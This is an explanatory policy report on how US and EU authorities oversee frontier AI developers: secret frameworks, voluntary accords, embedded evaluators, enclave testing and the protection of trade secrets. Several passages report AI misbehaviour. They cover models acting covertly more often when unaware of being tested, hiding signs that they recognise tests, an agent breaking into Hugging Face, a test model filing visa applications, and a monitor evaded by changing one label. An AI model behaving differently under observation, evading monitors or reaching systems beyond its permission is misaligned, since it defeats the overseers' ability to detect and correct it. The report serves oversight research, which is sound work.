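The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and went over it with companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish the text. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants who may know the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation still did not know them. The administration has not disclosed the thresholds, the covered models or the trusted partners, and smaller developers complained about this in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

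In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked Trump on 9 September to release the White House AI framework. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer could train its model to do badly on a published list of hacking tests, and the list might give hackers ideas. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* distinguishes the tests from the rules around them. Without revealing any test questions, the government could say what kinds of ability make a model covered, how much evidence it needs and how the NSA director reaches a decision. It could also publish the terms that protect developers' secrets, so that a start-up could read them before deciding whether to hand over its model.

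It is also unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, including allies, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. If it does, a developer could have to choose between honoring its agreement with the US government and complying with a lawful demand from the European Commission.

### Voluntary, or a licence in practice

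The order's text supports the administration's reading. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company that declines to take part breaks no rule in the order. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026) adds that officials have stressed that the framework is voluntary and describe it as a balance between American leadership and growing worries about cybersecurity.

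Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at a progressive think tank, thinks companies have no real choice. He made the argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and the title of his October analysis for Lawfare reflects it. He argues that the government's steps together amount to a licence, although no single step created one. The government now sets a standard for models, decides who gets them first and has approved a release date. It also showed with Anthropic what it can do to a company's products. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks later, and Conner is certain that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic.

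The order has also drawn criticism from the right, so Conner's politics do not explain his view. By 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The James Madison Institute fears that a government able to hold up a developer's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety, such as changes to what a model may say. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly gives early access to one party's national committee before an election but not to the other's.

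A calmer article in Semafor accepted that secret tests inspire little confidence, since nobody approves medicines that way. But it compared the present with aviation in the 1920s and suggested that the government has not yet developed a testing method significant enough to keep secret.

Conner's description fits the events of June and July more accurately. OpenAI wanted to release a model, the government asked it to wait, and OpenAI made the model generally available after the government agreed. This process worked like a licence, whatever the order calls it. But his evidence consists of two cases from before the framework was finished. It does not show what would happen to a company that declined to take part, because no company is known to have done so.

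The arrangement also lacks most of the protections that make an ordinary licence tolerable, such as published criteria, a deadline for an answer and the right to challenge a refusal in court. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the order as typical of an administration that prefers broad discretion to ordinary rulemaking. Conner accepts that a president may need to stop a dangerous model for a time, and he wants Congress to grant that power with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. This would also be better for developers, because they could prepare for a test they knew in advance.

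### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a further voluntary agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the internal and external auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also quotes a line saying that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

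The accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Apply minimum standards to those controls and try to have an independent board committee check its compliance |

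The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That fairly describes what went wrong at Hugging Face, so the accord is at least aimed at a real problem.

The accord is voluntary, but it is otherwise a pure case of company-based regulation because it applies to six named firms and covers how they govern themselves. It also spreads proprietary information less widely than any other measure here. The auditor will presumably see a great deal, but the reports go to the company's own board, and the published terms include no commitment to give the government or the public a copy. Illinois's legally required audits begin only in 2028, so the accord gives the companies a year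 of practice.

The task force that set the dates, called the Super Intelligence Force by the government, also wants AI companies to report accidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". In mid-October the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), one of its vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

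A jailbreak that nobody has exploited falls far short of a critical safety incident under New York's law. The federal system would therefore collect minor warnings that the state laws do not cover. But so far, a developer that doesn't report breaks no federal reporting rule, though it displeases officials who have shown that they can take its products off the market.

### Proposals for Congress

The leading bills would write parts of this into law. Representative Jay Obernolte has circulated a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act*, which Tech Policy Press describes as an attempt to fill the accountability gap left by the June order, with transparency duties, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious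 incident, giving lawmakers information that only the executive branch now has. Conner also names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with restrictions on models.

OpenAI has its own proposal, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarises as "reverse federalism". Congress would write the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and bar the states from making their own. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would become the main federal body for evaluating frontier models. It would also measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

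OpenAI would gain from this, since one set of reports is cheaper than three and Congress would presumably change the rules less often than fifty legislatures. But the offer has substance, because a company that wanted no duties would be unlikely to propose copying Illinois's audits.

The newest proposed disclosure concerns the use of AI to develop AI. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that developers tell the federal government how they use AI to make new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Existing rules barely cover this. The EU's form covers data, compute and energy, and the states ask for summaries of catastrophic risk, but neither requires a developer such as Larkfield to report what share of its research its own models now do.

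Officials would learn from the answer how soon the next model may arrive, and they would find out about models that outsiders don't know exist. The America First Policy Institute regards such undisclosed models as a loophole in federal policy, because the best models are the ones developers have just finished training and only they can use. The answer would also be among the most valuable things a rival could learn. If Larkfield had to explain which experiments its agents run and which they fail at, rivals could use the report as a guide to automating a laboratory. The government could instead require rough measures, such as the share of research tasks that agents complete without help, and still get most of what it needs.

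### The attempt to override the states

Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. His executive order of December 2025 tells federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". It gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The White House then asked Congress, in its National Policy Framework for AI, to override state AI laws, including those that regulate AI development. The plan would create no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

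An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind developers unless Congress or a court overrides them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers both laws prime targets for a challenge.

If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, the public would lose the safety frameworks and model reports, and developers would be left with the accord and a framework that most of them have not seen. OpenAI's proposal would avoid this by making the state duties federal first. New York's law already allows a milder version, in which its new office may accept federal incident reports instead of state ones if the federal standard is at least as strict and the developer sends the state a copy. Michael's reporting system could qualify one day, but only if the government writes down what companies have to report.

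## How much access inspectors need, and how secrets are protected during an inspection

A developer that reports to a regulator chooses which tests to run and how to describe the results. An outside inspector checking the report needs access to the model and, for some questions, to the company. More access lets the inspector answer more questions but exposes more of the developer's secrets.

### Seven levels of access

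The table runs from the least access to the most. An inspector at one level normally has the lower levels too.

| Access | What an inspector can find out | What stays hidden | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the developer promises and which results it reports | Whether the reports are accurate or complete | None |
| Black-box queries | How the model answers the inspector's own questions | What it could do without safeguards; whether it recognised a test | Outputs that a rival could train on |
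| Queries with safeguards removed | How much dangerous ability the model has | Why it behaves as it does | A version that will help with misuse |
| Internal reasoning and probabilities | Whether the model wrote that it suspected a test; how close it came to another answer | Anything it does not write out | Reasoning text, which is especially useful for distillation |
| White-box access to weights | What happens inside the model; what it does after retraining | How it acquired a tendency; how staff use it | Architecture, and the weights if the inspector can copy them |
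| Training data and logs | When a tendency appeared; what the company's own AI agents have done | Anything nobody recorded | Data mixture and training methods |
| Embedded evaluation | Whether safeguards work in daily use; what staff know but have not written down | Anything the company successfully withholds | Potentially anything an employee can see or overhear |

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether Larkfield's model would help someone break into a hospital's network. According to Larkfield's model card, the model refuses nearly all such requests. The inspector can try her own requests through an API. If the model gives her a working attack, she knows it would help. If it refuses, she knows that the safeguards blocked her requests as worded, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. To find that out, she needs a version without the safeguards. *Embedded Assessments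 for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the research institute GovAI, notes that outside evaluators have already tested such versions.

Access to a model's probabilities can greatly reduce the testing an inspector needs to do. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks a token. If Larkfield's model agrees to a harmful request once in 100 attempts, an inspector who sees only its answers needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it agree, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. If it agrees once in 100,000 attempts, she needs about 300,000. An inspector who can see the probabilities can estimate from a single request how likely the model is to begin its answer by agreeing.

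With white-box access, she could also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Larkfield could run her experiments on its own servers and return the measurements, so it would not have to give her a copy of the weights.

The weights reveal little about how the model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception, therefore wants outsiders to examine training runs as well. They would look at the versions of the model saved during training, the tasks and rewards used, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Charnock and colleagues think developers could allow this without giving away much, because training tasks are sensitive mainly in bulk. Larkfield could show the inspector a random sample of its tasks and let her query the saved versions through an API.

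Under the EU's Code of Practice, "adequate" access for a company's own evaluators can include the model's reasoning, activations and probabilities. Outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define that term, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) pointed out.

### Evidence that shallow tests mislead

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The evidence for this has since grown, mainly because newer models often detect when they are being tested.

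Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment the lab ran with OpenAI on o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The researchers measured how often o3 acted covertly. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which the model reasoned about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. A black-box tester could have measured the 13.2% rate but not discovered that the model's reasoning about being in a test was lowering it, because that requires editing the reasoning.

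These figures come from one model in artificial situations, so they do not show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. But the researchers changed only the reasoning, and the behaviour moved in the expected direction both times. This is good evidence that the suspicion made the model behave better.

Reading a model's written reasoning does not catch everything. When Anthropic looked for signs that its model Mythos Preview recognised tests, the model wrote that it did in 0.8% of cases, but a method that examines activations found unwritten signs in 6.5%. A newer method that translates activations into text found signs 16% of the time. The two activation methods are too different to compare directly, and nobody knows the true rate. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising tests, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

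Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it would use the access it is asking for. Anthropic's results are more persuasive because they go against its own interest, giving outsiders grounds to demand more from the company.

The timing of inspectors' access matters as well as its depth. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which the share of cases where o3 wrote about being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. An evaluator who saw only the finished model would not know that the share had risen or which training tasks might have caused it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing only finished models could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development.

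Even an inspector with every file on Larkfield's servers could reach the wrong result without a good test. Anthropic had complete access to an experimental model called "Hacker-Opus", but its automated tests did not detect the model's severe misalignment. The model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face.

Black-box tests remain useful when they find a dangerous ability. If a model writes a working attack, it has that ability, whether or not it detected the test. Reassuring results are less reliable, and regulators will mostly see those, because a company is unlikely to release a model that has just failed.

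### Evaluators inside the company

Some questions concern the company more than the model. For example, Larkfield may claim that software monitors everything its internal AI agents do, but an outsider with a copy of the model cannot check this. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, an invitation to an online workshop in January 2027, gives the AI Office's definition of embedded evaluation: qualified outsiders get "employee-like access" to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period.

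In the first such assessment, in March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The system monitored only activity it labelled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting altered the label. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so even a good test through an API would probably have missed it.

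The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach was more restricted. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on the premises but spent six, because OpenAI let them return to clear up questions about early versions of their report. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

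Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators use the company's systems directly, talk to its staff, and read its internal documents. Evaluators can then check each source against the others. For example, if a company's incident log contains no alerts for March, an engineer may remember that the monitor was switched off that month. The company should give evaluators whatever they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell them that reason.

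The GovAI paper also recommends continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every three months. A three-week visit costs less, but a developer may change its models, tools and monitoring soon afterwards. If Larkfield knows the date of the next visit, it can also make its practices look better beforehand. Unannounced visits would prevent this but are hard to arrange when evaluators need vetting, escorts and special laptops.

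Other industries already have resident inspectors. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two at every plant, and a federal banking regulator permanently stations inspectors at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These inspectors work for the state, and the company cannot choose or remove them, whereas an embedded evaluator works under an agreement that the developer can decline to renew.

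Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to confirm or disprove. If Larkfield claims that its monitor catches 95% of attempts by an agent to copy files without permission, evaluators can stage 200 attempts and count how many it catches. This gives the assessment a clear end point. However, evaluators could overlook dangers that Larkfield's claims don't cover, and vague claims are hard to disprove.

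More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. They want evaluators to have access equivalent to that of a developer's highly privileged employees, and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, if their findings are unflattering. They also want each company to host several organisations with different expertise. They regard embedded evaluation as a supplement to public transparency.

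### What OpenAI agreed to

The letter followed public promises from the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed it to hosting an outside team with desks, company laptops and ongoing access. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised outsiders employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot.

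The terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They allow six weeks of work from early December, and Transluce calls them "not comparable" to employee-level access. The table compares them with the letter.

| Subject | AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Transluce's agreement with OpenAI |
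|---|---|---|
| Models and data | The same as for senior staff who assess risk | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Redaction | Time-limited, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information" |
| Publication | Findings and evidence | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
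| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None; OpenAI pays for computing, devices and workspace |
| Access to the board | Prompt and unfiltered | A board committee gets the full report, and Transluce can raise concerns with it directly |

The restrictions on publication are the most serious. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI could object to nearly any passage, though Transluce may tell readers if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models at all, so it could not have told the public anything about a model like the prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

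According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. But if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes it risky for such an employee to tell them about a problem that managers have ignored.

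Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but agreed that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

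The agenda for the AI Office's January workshop covers many of the disputed points, including on what grounds and for how long a developer might redact or delay a report, and whether reports should indicate when missing material affects the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues would give developers a narrow right to redact and leave editorial control with the evaluator. They also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before publication. Allowing this would be a mistake, because developers would be most likely to withdraw when the findings were bad.

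### Who counts as independent

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questions how independent the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum are. He points out that people move between these organisations and the companies they assess. The head of one, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Much of the field has also grown with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made catastrophic risk from AI one of its main causes. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators have faced political attacks over these ties.

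An evaluator who hopes for a job at Larkfield may go easy on the company, and one whose donors fear a catastrophe may be too quick to see signs of it. The letter's specific conditions rule out evaluators that a developer owns, governs or pays according to the result. The letter covers charitable donors and former jobs only through a general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest.

The AI Office is developing a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence, which it discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. This is hard to achieve even without a fee. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI involves no payment, but OpenAI must approve the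 individual staff members and provides their computers.

### Developers' objections

Developers worry most about leaks. An evaluator working on site may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or learn how engineers solve a problem, and no contract can make her forget it. Charnock and colleagues suggest a period in which evaluators may not join a competitor, similar to the one-year restriction on senior American bank examiners working for a bank they have supervised. Under strict rules like this, an evaluator might pose less risk than Larkfield's own engineers, some of whom can go straight to a rival.

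Another objection is that an assessment creates evidence. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the company to hand over a security consultant's report. An evaluator's notes could likewise be used against Larkfield in a lawsuit, while a competitor that had refused assessment would have no such notes. This is a fair objection to a voluntary system, but it is also a reason to make assessments compulsory for everyone.

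Evaluations also take up the time of security, legal and engineering staff. This may burden the evaluators more than the developers, because few organisations are qualified to do evaluations and an evaluator working at OpenAI is unavailable for other work.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outside assessments can increase confidence in safety claims, but says its members use them "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditor.

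### Working under supervision

The simplest way to protect secrets is to let inspectors look at them without taking them away. Charnock and colleagues collect methods from banking, nuclear inspections and patent lawsuits. At Larkfield, they could work like this:

1. Larkfield and the inspectors agree which systems the inspection covers, and Larkfield creates accounts that open only those systems.
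2. The inspectors leave their phones outside and work on Larkfield's laptops in a locked room, away from unrelated teams.
3. Larkfield records which files they open, and staff escort them elsewhere in the building.
4. Before any notes leave, somebody checks them for secrets.

In American patent cases, experts already read an opponent's source code in a similar way, on a secured computer that they can't take copies from. For very sensitive material, this can be safer than remote access, because an inspector who connects over the internet needs login details that a hacker could steal. If those details gave deep access, the hacker might copy the model's weights or remove its safeguards.

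A locked room protects a model's weights much better than it protects ideas, because an inspector can memorise a training method but not Larkfield's weights, which take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Supervision can also weaken the inspection. If Larkfield records every prompt, it learns what the inspectors suspect, which is why the European Commission may restrict such logging during its own evaluations. Larkfield's lawyers can remove awkward evidence along with the secrets if they check the inspectors' notes. Leaving the notes with a neutral third party would reduce that risk.

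### Hardware that hides both sides' material

In an ordinary test, either the developer has to trust the evaluator with the model's weights, or the evaluator has to send the developer its questions and trust it not to train the model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside tests of proprietary models can work well only if both sides' material stays private.

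Secure hardware can achieve this with an enclave, a protected area of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. A test runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator approve the program that will run the test.
2. The chip loads the program and signs a certificate with the program's digital fingerprint, which would change if anybody altered the code.
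3. Each side checks the certificate, then sends its material in encrypted form: the developer its weights, the evaluator its questions.
4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave.
5. Only the results that both sides agreed on come out.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that also publishes a signed result, so that users can check whether the model they are using is the one that passed. Running the tests in Amazon's enclaves cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor. That is affordable for a one-time test, but the figure is a poor guide to the cost of testing Larkfield's model, because large models need specialised chips.

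On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent AI audits, tested it with unpublished questions from the benchmark group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own questions. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that let each side submit and approve code.

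*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier test of the method, which OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That test used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and part of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked revealing secrets. The 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides had real secrets to protect.

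The test was still modest. Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and the evaluators had only black-box access, which let them see how it answered questions. The enclave also ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust the hardware's protections to work against the company operating it. Someone also has to check that the model in the enclave is the one customers get.

An enclave could in principle support deeper inspection. The approved program could read the model's activations and return only a summary, showing an inspector how often the model detected that it was being tested without revealing any weights. But an inspector who noticed something odd would have to write a new program and get it approved, whereas one in Larkfield's office could just look further.

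### Proofs about a hidden model

Cryptography could protect the weights without a special chip. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For an AI model, it would involve these steps:

1. Larkfield computes a digital fingerprint of its weights and gives it to the inspector. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights, but Larkfield can no longer change them unnoticed.
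2. The inspector sends a question, and the model answers.
3. Larkfield produces a mathematical proof that the model with this fingerprint gave this answer to this question.
4. The inspector checks the proof on her own computer without seeing the weights.

This way, Larkfield could prove that the model it sells is the one an evaluator tested. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (2025), a dissertation on such methods, explores how to design systems that balance privacy with the ability to verify and audit a model.

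The main obstacle is computation. At two operations per weight for each token, a 500-token answer from Larkfield's model takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 500 = 4 × 10^14 operations. The proof has to cover all of them, and producing it takes far more computation than generating the answer. For a test with 100,000 questions, an enclave is more realistic.

An ordinary server can compute the fingerprint alone for 800 gigabytes within an hour or so. If Larkfield had to deposit a fingerprint of every model it released, an inspector on its premises could later recompute it to check that she was examining the right weights. She would not need an elaborate proof, but she would have to trust or inspect the computer that did the calculation.

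A valid proof also shows only that a particular model produced a particular answer, not whether the question was a good test or whether anyone at Larkfield reads the monitoring system's alerts.

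## How the law protects secrets once a regulator holds them

An inspection or a request for information can leave copies of a developer's secrets with outsiders. Technical protections such as locked rooms limit what they can take away, and the law has to govern what they do with the information they still obtain.

### Why giving a secret to a regulator need not destroy it

Suppose Larkfield sends the AI Office a description of how it filters training data. The method can remain a trade secret because rival engineers still don't know it, even though a few officials do. Larkfield has also taken reasonable steps to protect the method, since the officials have a legal duty to keep it confidential. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, any disclosure that EU or national law requires is lawful, so the officials have not misappropriated anything.

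Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes the same case for confidential disclosure to authorities, but relies partly on the claim that Article 9 of the directive covers regulators as well as courts. The text of Article 9 applies only to lawsuits over stolen or misused trade secrets, where it lets judges restrict who sees documents and attends hearings. A regulator's duty of secrecy has to come from another law, such as the AI Act.

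If someone stole Larkfield's description from the AI Office and posted it online, the method would no longer be secret, though Larkfield could sue the thief and perhaps a rival that knowingly used the stolen text. Larkfield could also weaken its legal position by sending the description to an authority whose files are open to the public without asking for confidentiality, because a court might then doubt that it had taken reasonable steps to keep the method secret.

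A partial leak does less damage. If outsiders learn only that Larkfield scores web pages with a small model, that model's training examples and the cutoff score can remain secret.

### What EU officials must do with a secret

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must have adequate cybersecurity. They must also delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose.

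Deleting files is a valuable protection because nobody can steal them afterwards. But Article 78 sets no fixed deadline for deletion, and the Commission can have up to ten years to fine a developer, so it could reasonably keep Larkfield's test logs for much of that time.

The article makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. An official who discovered that Larkfield had falsified its test results and told a newspaper might rely on this exception, although under EU staff rules she would normally be expected to report the falsification internally first.

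Officials also have a personal duty of professional secrecy under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids them to reveal confidential information about companies, even after they leave their jobs. The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 applies the same duty to the outside experts it appoints. The Commission can discipline its own staff, and can even withhold part of a retired official's pension. It has less power over outside experts, because it can end their appointments, but that is little deterrent once the work is over.

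Members of the public can ask for the Commission's documents under a 2001 regulation. The Commission must refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. EU courts generally presume that the files of competition investigations are confidential, and the Commission would probably argue that the same presumption applies to its AI files.

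### When a rival has a right to see the evidence

Suppose the Commission wants to fine one of Larkfield's rivals for testing its model's hacking ability too superficially. The Commission's file includes Larkfield's hacking tests, which officials used to show what a competent developer does. The rival has a right to see the evidence against it, but Larkfield does not want a competitor to read its tests.

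Article 8 of the implementing regulation deals with this conflict by treating the rival's staff differently from its outside advisers. Access begins after the Commission sends the rival its preliminary findings.

| Part of the file | The rival's own staff | The rival's named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that the preliminary findings mention | With secrets blacked out | Normally in full |
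| Other documents from companies | Normally nothing | Normally in full |
| Internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel | Nothing | Nothing |

The rival must give the Commission the advisers' names in advance. The advisers must sign terms that forbid them from showing the documents to anyone who has not signed, including their client, and from using them outside the case and related ones. The Commission may require them to read some documents on its premises. Competition lawyers call this arrangement a confidentiality ring. According to Oxford Law Blogs, the EU's Court of Justice accepted in *RegioJet*, a competition case, that national courts may use such rings.

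If the rival's lawyer thinks her client cannot defend itself without knowing how Larkfield scored a particular test, she has one week to ask for a version the client can read. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, where giving the client that version is indispensable to the rival's defence. It first asks Larkfield for consent, and decides itself if Larkfield refuses.

In exceptional cases, the Commission can also withhold a document from the outside advisers. It must weigh the harm Larkfield would probably suffer from disclosure against the document's importance for the rival's right to be heard. The Commission might withhold a working attack on widely used software, particularly if the rival could answer the accusation from a description of the attack.

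The technical experts are the weak point, because many people who can judge a hacking test work in the industry or may want to. An expert who joins the rival, or another company in the same market, during the investigation or within three years of its end must tell the Commission and confirm that she no longer has access to the documents. But the regulation does not forbid the move, and she will still remember what she read.

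Under Article 9, the Commission can set a deadline for Larkfield to justify every claim of secrecy, document by document, and to supply a redacted version with a short description of what each redaction covers. If Larkfield does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential.

The Commission may also reject a claim, or decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. Larkfield then has one week to object. If it does, the Commission can still order disclosure in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before releasing anything. To prevent the release, Larkfield would have to ask the EU's General Court during that week to suspend the decision.

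These rules can protect a secret only if the redactions work. In 2023, when the US government was trying to block Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, Sony submitted a document with figures covered in black marker. The figures were still legible in the scanned copy, so the public learned that two of Sony's games had each cost more than $200 million to develop.

### Who decides whether something is secret

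A company that claims a trade secret benefits if the claim is accepted, so it matters whether anyone else checks it. The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

An Austrian phone company refused a woman, called CK in court papers, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. CK requested this information from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company behind the assessment. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but claimed that a trade secret allowed it to withhold further details.

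According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian court ruled for CK in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the company had already done enough. CK sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought she should get the data about her, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

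According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure it actually applied, so that CK could understand which data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm alone would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might help more. This removes part of the conflict, since a company can often give a useful explanation without revealing its formula.

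If a company believes that even the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not permit such a rule.

This process takes time and expertise. In *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects further disputes about when and how companies should consult an authority, and more work for the authorities. CK's case had already continued for more than five years after the first court's ruling.

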